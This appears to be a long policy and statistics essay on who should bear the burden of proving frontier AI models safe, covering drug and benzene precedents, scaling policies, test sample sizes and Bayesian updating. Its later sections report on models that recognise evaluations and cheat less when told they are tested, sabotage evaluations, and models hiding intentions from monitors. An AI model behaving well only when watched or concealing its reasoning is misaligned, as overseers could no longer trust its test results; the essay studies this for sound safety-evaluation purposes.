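One reason to place the burden of proof on the developer is that it holds the evidence, including the model, the training records and the staff who know where the problems were. The developer can also choose what to publish. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) recall in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened users in early 2023. Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on the choices that led to them.

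A developer's superior knowledge of its model is a weaker reason to give it the burden of proof when outsiders can get the same information. In Schaffer v. Weast, the school district knew far more than Brian Schaffer's parents did, but the Supreme Court declined to shift the burden to the district, partly because the law already let parents see the school's records on their child and get an independent evaluation at public expense. Similarly, a regulator that can inspect a model and hire its own testers could fairly carry more of the burden than one that depends on what the company publishes.

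Probabilities matter because the party with the burden of proof will present evidence only when it helps that party's case. Hay and Spier multiply each side's cost of making its case by the chance that its case is true, and give the burden to the side with the smaller product. Suppose a developer would spend $2 million to show that a safe model is safe, and a regulator would spend $30 million to show that a dangerous model is dangerous. If one model in ten is dangerous, the expected cost is $1.8 million if the developer has the burden and $3 million if the regulator does, so the developer should have it. If one in a hundred is dangerous, the expected costs are $1.98 million and $0.3 million, so the regulator should have it.

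That result depends on Hay and Spier's assumption that both sides know what the evidence shows. A regulator outside the company often won't know this. If a dangerous model would do $100 billion of harm, and the regulator overlooked one dangerous model in a hundred, the expected loss would be $10 million for every model reviewed, far more than the $1.7 million saved by putting the burden on the regulator.

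By default, courts usually require whoever wants to change the present state of affairs to justify the change. This rule is hard to apply to AI because releasing a new model changes the world, while blocking the release changes what the developer is legally free to do. Courts generally start from the existing legal position, so where no law requires permission to release a model, the regulator is likely to bear the burden. What happens during the dispute can be decided separately. In special education disputes, for example, the child stays in the current placement regardless of who has to prove the case. A law could likewise keep a new model off the market during a review, even if the regulator bore the burden of proof.

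It also seems fair that the developer should pay for the proof, because it collects the revenue from a release while strangers may suffer much of the harm. But a party that profits from a favourable answer is a poor judge of its own evidence, which is a reason to have someone else check that evidence, even if the developer pays for it.

The standard of proof already accounts for which error is worse through the cost ratio, so using that judgment again to assign the burden of persuasion would count it twice. The judgment does help decide what the board should do when nobody produces evidence. Suppose the board thinks an untested model is 90% likely to be safe. That exceeds the illustrative standard of 0.80 for continuing training, so the board could let training go on unless someone produced a reason for concern. It falls short of the 0.995 standard for general release, so the board should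 hold the model until the developer produced evidence. The burden of production passes from the objector to the developer between these two steps, although nobody has learned anything new about the model.

*A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* (Sanchirico, 2008) concludes that when a dispute concerns how one party behaved, putting the burden of proof on the other party gives the strongest incentive for good behaviour. This may be a reason to make the accuser prove carelessness when a court reviews an AI accident. It has less bearing on permission to release a model, where the question is what the model will do.

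### Two precedents: new drugs and benzene

American drug law sets different defaults for the first human trial and for sale. Before the first trial, the company sponsoring the drug files an application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows the trial to begin after 30 days unless the FDA imposes a "clinical hold". The sponsor still has a burden of production, because the FDA can impose a hold when the application contains too little information to assess the risk.

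The Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987) exempts a drug in such a trial from premarket approval requirements. To sell the drug, the sponsor must show that it is safe and provide "substantial evidence" that it works, which means adequate and well-controlled studies. If the sponsor fails to persuade the agency, the drug stays off the market.

The switch makes sense for two reasons. A first trial exposes only a few consenting volunteers, whom doctors watch closely, while sale exposes the public. The sponsor also cannot have results from human trials before it runs any. AI developers face the same difficulty, since they cannot test a model before training it.

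A default of this kind works only if the agency can respond in time. Some commenters wanted most holds to take effect only after sponsors had exhausted their appeals. In *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, the FDA defended its fast procedures by pointing out how little time its reviewers had. An AI regulator with a handful of specialists might let most training plans through because it failed to read them in time.

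The regulation of benzene went the other way. Benzene, which is used in fuels, solvents and pesticides, causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted concentration in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had not found that 10 parts per million caused leukaemia, but its policy was to presume that a carcinogen had no safe level unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. When OSHA proposed the rule, it asked for comments on whether 1 part per million was feasible, but not on whether 10 was dangerous.

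The U.S. Supreme Court struck the rule down in 1980. Four justices held that OSHA had exceeded its power by making industry prove that a safe level existed. They reasoned that a workplace is unsafe only if it poses a significant risk, and that OSHA must find such a risk before it regulates. Three of the four added that OSHA had to show the risk was "at least more likely than not". They did not require anything close to scientific certainty, and said OSHA need not wait for deaths.

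Benzene had been in use for decades, and over a million American workers were exposed to it on the job, whereas a new drug has no customers yet. That difference helps explain why the burdens differ, but the justices relied mainly on the wording of a statute, which authorised standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces. Congress could have put the burden on industry, as it did for drugs. A legislature that wants AI developers to bear the burden should therefore say so, because an agency with only a general instruction to keep AI safe might have to prove the risk itself, as OSHA had to.

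A scheme for AI could combine the two precedents. A developer might file a plan before a large training run and begin after a fixed period unless the regulator objected. The developer would then have to persuade the regulator before general release. After release, the regulator would have to show a significant risk to withdraw the model. The scheme's weak point is that it compares early AI development to a small drug trial. A model used throughout a company's own research can affect far more people than a few volunteers, and those outside the company have not consented.

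### The dispute over AI

In 2023, AI companies began to adopt responsible scaling policies, which promise stricter safeguards once a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability. People working on AI safety argued online about who bore the burden of proof under these policies. Critics thought it fell on outsiders, and that a company could keep building more capable models until somebody proved that one was highly dangerous. Some people in the field seemed content for companies to release any model in which independent testers found nothing wrong. Defenders replied that a company obliged to test its own models already carries the burden, and that a good policy would require a high-quality safety argument before each risky step.

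Separating the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuasion removes much of this disagreement. The policies required companies to produce evidence, but whether companies also had to persuade anyone depended on what happened when a result was unclear. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic settled this for its own models in October 2024, when it replaced a fixed set of tests with a requirement for an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough below each capability threshold.

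Anthropic (2026) reports that its models came to pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The uncertainty was enough for Anthropic to adopt the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but the company found that it made a weak case for action by governments and other companies.

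*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the law put the burden of proof on developers. Regulators would set a maximum acceptable risk for each type of harm, and developers would have to show that their risks were below it. Their evidence could cover the model's behaviour, internal workings and training, as well as the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans. The illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock. The proposal gives no time period for these figures, which makes them hard to compare with other limits.

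The proposed standard would also be very hard to meet. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that, as of 2024, research on models' inner workings had not produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen an affirmative case. Even with better science, the chance of an overlooked mistake in the safety case could easily exceed 1 in 100,000. The stronger part of the proposal is that a public body decides how much risk is acceptable and the company has to prove that it stays within that limit.

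Casper and colleagues examine the burden of proof on people who propose regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom of California, for example, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. They argue that such a high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect harms that are new, hard to measure or visible only to companies. Nine successful launches before the *Challenger* disaster made the space shuttle look safer than it was. Casper and colleagues also describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation.

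The tobacco comparison shows that companies can abuse a demand for evidence, but it doesn't show that any particular demand is dishonest. Casper and colleagues argue more persuasively that governments should start with rules that make companies document, test and disclose, because otherwise the evidence that critics ask for may never exist. Seventeen researchers who called for evidence-based policy asked for a high evidentiary standard when a policy is "highly committal", but a duty to disclose test results commits a government to much less than a ban does. A mistaken disclosure rule wastes some money and staff time, so by the cost ratio, a disclosure rule needs much less proof.

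### Objections to a burden on developers

Some people object that nobody can prove a negative. In the 2023 argument, one participant thought that making developers prove safety beyond a reasonable doubt would amount to a ban, since nobody knew what such a proof would look like. The objection is strong against a demand for zero risk, which is roughly what OSHA's policy required of the benzene industry, but much weaker against a demand to show, to a stated level of confidence, that a risk is below a stated limit. Developers may not yet be able to show even that for the most capable models, in which case the burden does amount to a ban.

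Heavy burdens can also protect established companies from competition. If a safety case costs $10 million, it adds 1% to the cost of a $1 billion training run and 50% to that of a $20 million one. A regulator can reduce the problem by asking for full safety cases only from developers of the most capable models. Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work, and suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models. Established companies gain more protection if models already on the market escape review, because the burden could then keep out a newcomer's safer model while an older one stays on sale.

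A more difficult objection is that if only some developers accept a heavy burden of proof, they will slow down and may lose the lead to careless competitors. This objection has had the most influence on what companies promise.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. This implied that it would stop if it could not keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, removed that language and turned several duties that Anthropic had accepted alone into recommendations for the whole industry, including strong protection against model theft by well-resourced attackers such as governments. In version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic still recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that they have contained the most serious risks, but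 it does not promise to follow all its recommendations if others don't.

The old commitment also had an exception. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace it to 2023, when Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless bad actor. The second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was passing, or about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

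Anthropic's current policy commits it to delaying development in two cases, both involving models able to automate much of AI research. If Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. If it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay as needed to match their overall risk reduction. Anthropic also commits to making a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard where the cost is similar, though not necessarily to delaying for it.

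These conditions reverse the effect of doubt. Under the old exception, Anthropic could do less only after reaching a conclusion about a rival, whereas it now has to do more only if it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies. It says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances, but this is a statement of intent, so whoever wants the pause still bears the burden of proof.

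The frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025 also had clauses about rivals. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 let the company relax its safeguards if it had rigorously confirmed that another developer had released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI also had to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was looser. It presented its safeguards as recommendations for the industry, and the company's own adoption of them could depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it did not require DeepMind to confirm what any rival had done.

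All these clauses rely in some way on marginal risk, the risk that one developer's model adds to what others already pose. Suppose five companies offer models that are equally useful to a terrorist group. The group's attack has a 1% chance of success with any one of the models and a 0.1% chance with none. If one company withdraws its model, the group switches to another and the risk stays at 1%. Each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, although together the five have made an attack ten times as likely to succeed. Appealing to marginal risk is much less convincing for a model that might cause harm on its own initiative, because the existence of a rival's dangerous model does not make that harm any less likely.

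A developer that makes a marginal risk argument should have to prove it. O'Connor notes that courts may put the burden on defendants who claim an exemption or raise an affirmative defence, which is a reason to escape liability even if the accusation is true. The argument "Our model is dangerous, but others are too" has the same form as an affirmative defence. Anthropic accepts part of this burden. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve its regular risk reports, but if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. The report must then compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation.

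Anthropic gives three reasons for the overhaul: its tests could not settle whether models had crossed the thresholds, governments were moving slowly, and some of the stronger safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, that called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". The policy adds that if careful developers stopped while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it says this situation has not yet arisen.

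Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding Anthropic's new reports. A real pause would also have warned governments more credibly than a published admission of high risk would. In their view, Anthropic let people believe the old promise was more binding than it was. They also point out that a company that sees collective action as the problem should push harder for regulation, and they suggest promises it could keep whatever its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

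They nevertheless came to see the change more favourably. They doubted Anthropic would have paused, and preferred an open admission to a promise the company would not keep. Anthropic's existing safeguards also stayed in place. If the company had kept the old promise and relied on the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't.

Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also made the change because the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since a declaration could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Any company that judges whether it has met a heavy burden it set for itself faces the same temptation. Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must make safety arguments and which arguments are adequate. For now, its policy requires outside review of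 a risk report only in limited circumstances, such as when the report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

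## Turning test results into justified confidence

A developer that bears the burden of proof will usually try to meet it with test results. To compare those results with a standard of proof, a board has to work out the probability that the model is safe, given the results. That probability depends on how many tests the model passed and how often an unsafe model would have passed them.

### A run of clean tests

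In the simplest case, testers run n independent tests and the model fails none of them. A failure might be a harmful answer, or it might be success at a dangerous task. If the model's true failure rate is p, it passes each test with probability 1 − p and all n with probability (1 − p)^n. To claim with confidence C that the rate is below p, the testers need a run so long that a model with a failure rate of p would get through it only 1 − C of the time:

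(1 − p)^n = 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the number of tests:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence, the numerator is ln 0.05, or about −3, and for small p the denominator is close to −p, so n is about 3 / p. After n clean tests, the testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 / n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

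Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 1,000 tries takes 2,995 tests with no failures. Showing with 99% confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 tries takes about 46,000. Most of the increase comes from the lower failure rate, which requires ten times as many tests, and the higher confidence level adds only about half as many again. Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may not be low enough for a popular product, since a million requests of the relevant kind would still produce about 100 failures.

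Requiring a perfect score can hold back models that meet the safety limit. A model that fails once in 10,000 tries is ten times better than a limit of 1 in 1,000 requires, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least one of the 2,995 tests. Testers can make this mistake less often by deciding in advance to allow one failure, but they then need about 4,740 tests.

The 95% describes the testing method, which would pass a model at the limit one time in 20. The 95% is not the probability that this particular model is safe, because that probability also depends on what the board knew before the tests.

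### Calling a dangerous capability absent

Testers can use the same reasoning to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, sets out the problem formally. The tester chooses a threshold rate, runs a number of independent trials and counts the successes. The tester can call the capability absent only if the results are strong enough to conclude that the model's true success rate is below the threshold.

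The paper gives exact tests for any number of trials, with curves showing their power, here the chance that a test clears a model that lacks the capability. It also adapts Wald's sequential testing. If the model really lacks the capability, the sequential version can cut the average number of trials by as much as 40% without weakening the guarantees.

Testing for several capabilities creates more chances to be wrong. If a model has ten dangerous capabilities and the developer runs an independent test for each at 95% confidence, the chance of wrongly calling at least one absent can reach 40%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer two corrections. The simpler one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error among the ten tests, so each must reach 99.5% confidence. At a threshold of 1 in 1,000, that takes 5,296 clean trials per capability instead of 2,995. A board that would clear the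 model only if all ten tests came back clean could skip the correction, because a model with even one dangerous capability would still have to pass the test for it. The correction matters when a company acts on each finding separately, such as by relaxing biological safeguards after one test and cyber safeguards after another.

When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data, they found that several widely cited reports that models lacked certain capabilities relied on too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims. For example, fifty trials without a success show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 6%, which isn't enough to claim that the model succeeds less than once in 100 tries.

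*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies similar calculations to eight widely used test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. Seven of the eight are big enough to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 100, which takes 299 prompts. None is big enough to show that it is below 1 in 1,000. A model that fails at that rate would get a perfect score on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, 59% of the time. The comparison is rough, since one of the suites measures whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests. But the conclusion that current suites can assess common harms but are far too small for rare catastrophes depends only on their size.

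Small trials with human participants can mislead in the same way. Suppose 2 of 20 people complete a dangerous task without the model's help and 5 of 20 complete it with help. The difference is not statistically significant, yet the model may have more than doubled people's chances of completing the task. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends an equivalence test, in which researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would matter and must then show that the true effect is smaller. It also recommends trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would cause concern.

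### Why real evidence is weaker than the formula

The formula assumes independent tests, but test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that handles one prompt well will probably handle its near-copies well too. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 3,000 prompts with no failures count as about 880 independent ones and support a limit of about 1 in 290 instead of 1 in 1,000. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation, and also warns against counting every prompt in an expert's attack as a separate trial, since 100 prompts that an expert adapts one by one to the model's replies make up a single trial.

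Refusals can also inflate n, the number of tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed case, but two of the models often refused to engage with the work. A refusal doesn't show what the model would have done if it had accepted the task, so a tester who wants to rule out sabotage should leave refusals out of n.

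A clean result is also weak evidence about real use if the tests don't resemble it. Kaur compared two popular sets of test prompts with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the test prompts were roughly three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't measure how closely the tests resemble real attacks. More generally, if a model misbehaves only on a kind of request that is common in use but missing from the tests, it will pass every test, no matter how many the developer runs.

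Tests for dangerous abilities may also fail to draw out everything a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes test results as a lower bound on ability, because someone with better prompts or tools might get the model to complete a task it failed in testing. The tasks are often stand-ins for the dangerous activity itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, points out that testers can't watch an amateur build a biological weapon with a model's help, so they may check whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice exam on making a pathogen.

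Testers can measure part of this weakness with positive controls, which are models they already know have the ability. If their procedure fails to bring out the ability in seven of ten such models, finding nothing in a new model is only about 1.4 times as likely when the model lacks the ability as when it has it. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never publish this failure rate.

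An allowance for better prompts and tools also has to cover techniques that nobody has invented yet. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers who argue that a model is unable to cause serious harm to show a large margin of safety. The AI Security Institute similarly says that confidence in such an argument should fall as the model's scores approach the level that would cause concern.

### Failures too rare to test for

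Software engineers faced the problem of rare failures decades ago, when aviation authorities wanted critical aircraft systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered this target reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. But they showed that nobody could establish by testing that a system met the target.

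If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t). The program therefore has even odds of lasting as long again as it already has. Even odds of a billion more hours would require a billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 114,000 years. A thousand copies running at once would still need 114 years.

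Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less. In one command and control system, the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, so the rest take longer to show up. A fix can also introduce a new fault. AI developers who train away each bad behaviour that testers find should expect something similar.

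A good track record helps only modestly. If a method has produced n safe systems out of n, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the chance that the next will be safe is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes, that is 11/12, or about 92%. Mathematical proofs can support stronger claims, but they apply to a description of the software and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining all these sources of evidence would still leave engineers far short of justifying a claim of one failure in a billion hours, unless they began with very strong and well-founded beliefs about the system.

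The same arithmetic rules out direct testing for the strictest limits proposed for AI. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative limit of a one-in-ten-million chance of catastrophe per year. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit would take about 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe.

Engineers can instead design the surrounding system so that no single piece of software needs to be so reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate systems. An AI developer might likewise test a model and a monitor separately. If the model attempted something harmful once in 1,000 tasks and the monitor missed one in 1,000 of those attempts, harm would get through once in a million tasks. About 3,000 tests of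 each with no failures could support the two figures.

That multiplication is valid only if the model and the monitor fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same job. Using several versions together improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because some inputs were hard for every program. A disguised request could similarly get past both a model and its monitor, particularly if the two are similar models.

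Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the subject and found the basic message still valid. Faster computers had made much longer test runs possible, but doubt had shifted to other things, such as the reliability of the program that marked the results. AI developers have this problem whenever one model grades another. If the grader randomly misses one harmful answer in five, the testers need 25% more clean tests to support the same claim. If it always misses a certain kind of harm, more tests won't reveal it. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the idea, often attributed to them, that testing has a fixed numerical limit. How much an engineer can show depends on the system and the evidence available.

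### Updating on a test result

Bayes' rule turns a test result into the probability that the board needs. The board starts with the odds that the model is safe and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of the result:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

Suppose the board puts the probability that a model is safe at 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1. Safe models pass a test 95% of the time and unsafe ones pass it 10% of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5. A pass therefore raises the odds to 38 to 1, a probability of 0.97. A fail has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.90, or 1/18, and would lower the probability from 0.80 to 0.18.

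A probability of 0.97 would meet the illustrative standard for internal deployment but not the one for general release. To reach 0.995 from 0.80, the board needs a likelihood ratio of about 50, so fewer than 2% of unsafe models can be allowed to pass. Pollanen applied the same arithmetic to tools for predicting violence, whose likelihood ratios were far too low.

The starting probability matters as much as the test. If a safe model is about nine times as likely to pass a test as an unsafe one, a pass raises a prior of 0.80 to 0.97, but a prior of 0.50 to only 0.90. For the same reason, 95% confidence can correspond to quite different probabilities of safety. A nearly perfect model will almost always get through 2,995 tests without a failure, while one that fails once in 1,000 tries will do so 5% of the time, so a clean run is about 20 times as likely from the nearly perfect model. That result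 raises the probability that the model is the nearly perfect one from 0.80 to about 0.99, but from 0.20 to only 0.83.

Likelihood ratios also show how quickly a clean result becomes less informative as failures become rarer. In Kaur's calculations, a perfect score on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely from a model that fails once in 200 tries as from one that fails once in 100. When the rates are 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 1,000, the ratio is only 1.3. At 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 10,000, it is about 1.03, so the board learns almost nothing from a perfect score about which rate is correct.

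### Models that recognise tests

A pass is weaker evidence of safety if unsafe models can recognize a test and behave well during it. If this raised the share of unsafe models that pass from 10% to 60%, the likelihood ratio would fall from 9.5 to about 1.6. A pass would then raise the board's confidence from 0.80 to only 0.86, which is not enough for internal deployment.

Running more tests of the same kind won't solve this. Unsafe models could have a 60% pass rate because about 56% of them recognise the test and always pass, while the rest pass 10% of the time. If the models that recognise the first test also recognise the second, passing the second raises the probability that a model is safe from 0.864 to just 0.866. No number of further passes would raise it to 0.88. If no unsafe models recognised the tests, two independent passes would raise it above 0.99. Kaur argues more generally that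 if a model adopts a single strategy once it suspects a test, that strategy limits how much all the tests together can reveal.

By 2026, models commonly suspected that they were being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, cites AI Security Institute tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the system card (the safety document published with a model) for the later Claude Mythos 5.2 showed more test awareness than in three earlier Claude models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes a rapid rise in test awareness among Chinese models. Because models often recognise a test without saying so, the true frequency is hard to establish.

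To decide how far to discount a pass, the board needs to know how much suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour, and cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives little or no estimate of this. Knowing how often the model suspects a test isn't enough, because a model that suspects one almost everywhere, including in real use, might behave the same way in real use as in tests.

Experiments disagree on how much a model's behaviour changes when it is told it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line that described the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but barely changed the previous version's rate. This was a few days' work on one environment, but such a pattern would make a pass misleading. Hsu and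 Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse on OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose did, and correct and false descriptions of that purpose had opposite effects.

A developer could estimate the discount by training some models to misbehave and testing them with and without clues that they are in a test. The board would then use the higher of the two pass rates for unsafe models. This is only an estimate, since a more capable new model may notice clues that the reference models missed.

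### Combining evidence without counting it twice

A safety case usually cites several kinds of evidence. If they are independent, meaning that an unsafe model that passes one is no more likely to pass another, the board can multiply their likelihood ratios. Three items with a ratio of 5 each would have a combined ratio of 125, enough to raise a probability of 0.80 to 0.998. But the items might be a test, an expert who read the test results, and a report that quotes the expert. If the expert and the report add no evidence of their own, the combined ratio is still 5, and the probability rises only to 0.95.

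Most evidence falls between these extremes. To find the ratio for a second test, the board should suppose that the model is unsafe and has passed the first, and ask how likely it would be to pass the second. If the same trick would get it through both, the second adds little. Using different methods therefore usually adds more than repeating the same one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three: fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits in which people actively try to make the model misbehave. Monitoring can catch a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test. But a monitor and an audit could both fail if they rely on the model's written reasoning and the model has learned to conceal its intentions there.

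Another mistake is to multiply final probabilities instead of likelihood ratios. Suppose two teams start with the same estimate, a 20% chance that a model is unsafe. One studies the model's training, the other studies its behaviour, and both still estimate 20%. Neither team's findings change the odds, so the combined estimate should also be 20%. Multiplying the two figures gives 4%, which is wrong because it counts the starting estimate twice.

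The same caution applies to likelihoods expressed in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. It cites four lines of support: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training these models received, and an assessment of their behaviour. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify "very unlikely" if each adds evidence that the others don't. But if earlier models also recognised their tests, past experience and the current assessment would share a weakness. The report warns that such evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

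When the board can't estimate how an assumption affects the evidence, it can calculate a lower bound on the probability that the model is safe. Suppose the tests would justify a probability of 0.99 if they drew out the model's full abilities, and the board is 90% sure that they did. If it treats the model as unsafe whenever the assumption is false, the lower bound is 0.90 × 0.99, or about 0.89. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this as a conservative way to handle doubtful assumptions. The calculation also shows that better evidence about the assumption could help much more than another thousand tests, which could add at most 0.01 to the 0.99.

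### When a grade is more honest than a number

Aviation regulators conceded in their guidance that no available method could estimate the probability of software errors with enough confidence, so they asked for good engineering practice and documentation instead of a number. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this amounted to demanding a very low failure rate and then accepting evidence that could not show it. In 2011 they reported that some engineers they respected still opposed using probabilities for design faults because they saw this as a waste of effort and a temptation to self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini replied that a calculation showing little ground for confidence is useful, because people then know not to rely on the system.

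Numerical and verbal statements of confidence both have a place in a safety case. A count such as "no failures in 3,000 independent tests" should be reported with the upper limit it places on the failure rate, which is easy to calculate. Many developers don't publish enough data for others to calculate it. In nine public disclosures, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact number of failures and an exact number of trials. The probability that a model is hiding its intentions is harder to quantify. If one reviewer would put it at 2% and another at 20%, with no data to choose between them, "0.93 likely to be safe" gives a false impression of precision. Reporting a grade such as "moderate confidence", with the reasons for it, is more honest.

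If a grade of "unlikely" could mean 5% or 30%, the board can't tell whether it meets a standard of 0.95, so the developer should assign a range to each word before the results come in. The board can also calculate how rarely unsafe models must pass a test for a pass to meet the standard. In the example with a prior of 0.80 and a test that safe models pass 95% of the time, unsafe models must pass no more than 20% of the time to meet the 0.95 standard. Experts who can't give an exact pass rate may still agree that it is well below 20%, or well above it. If they can't agree on that, the test has not met the standard.

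## Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold

Tests often leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, so a company needs a rule for doubtful cases. It could treat the threshold as crossed only if the evidence shows that it has been, or it could use a rule-out test, which treats the threshold as crossed unless the evidence shows that the model is still below it. If either rule requires 95% confidence, the choice between them decides every case where the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is between 5% and 95%, as it did for Ana and Ben.

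A company that promises to act whenever it "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a capability threshold needs to state, as a number, how much doubt would trigger action. Testers can never be certain that a model lacks an ability they failed to find, so without a number the company must either act every time or decide privately how much doubt is enough.

### How the response affects the standard

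Suppose the evidence gives an 85% chance that a company's model has not crossed a threshold for helping with cyberattacks. If the company treats the model as below the threshold and is wrong, the expected harm is $570 million. The right decision depends on what the company would do if it treated the threshold as crossed.

If the company would only add safeguards, wrongly treating the threshold as crossed might waste $30 million in engineering work and lost customers. The cost ratio is then 570 / 30, or 19:1, so the company needs to be 95% sure that the model is below the threshold. It is only 85% sure, so it should treat the threshold as crossed.

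If crossing the threshold would instead trigger a long halt that costs $190 million, the ratio is 3:1 and the standard is 0.75. The same evidence now clears the model. Treating it as below the threshold has an expected cost of 0.15 × $570 million, or about $86 million. The expected cost of an unneeded halt is 0.85 × $190 million, or about $162 million, against about $26 million for unneeded safeguards. (These figures assume that either response would prevent all the harm.)

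For a given expected harm, a more drastic response needs stronger evidence of danger. Companies reserve drastic responses for the worst dangers, but the formula already includes the severity of the danger. If the expected harm were ten times as great, the ratio for a halt would be 30:1 and the standard about 0.97, so the company should halt at 85%.

So a company shouldn't let one yes-or-no finding trigger every response. At 85%, this company should add the safeguards now and keep testing to find out whether it needs to halt.

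### Anthropic's weapons and research thresholds

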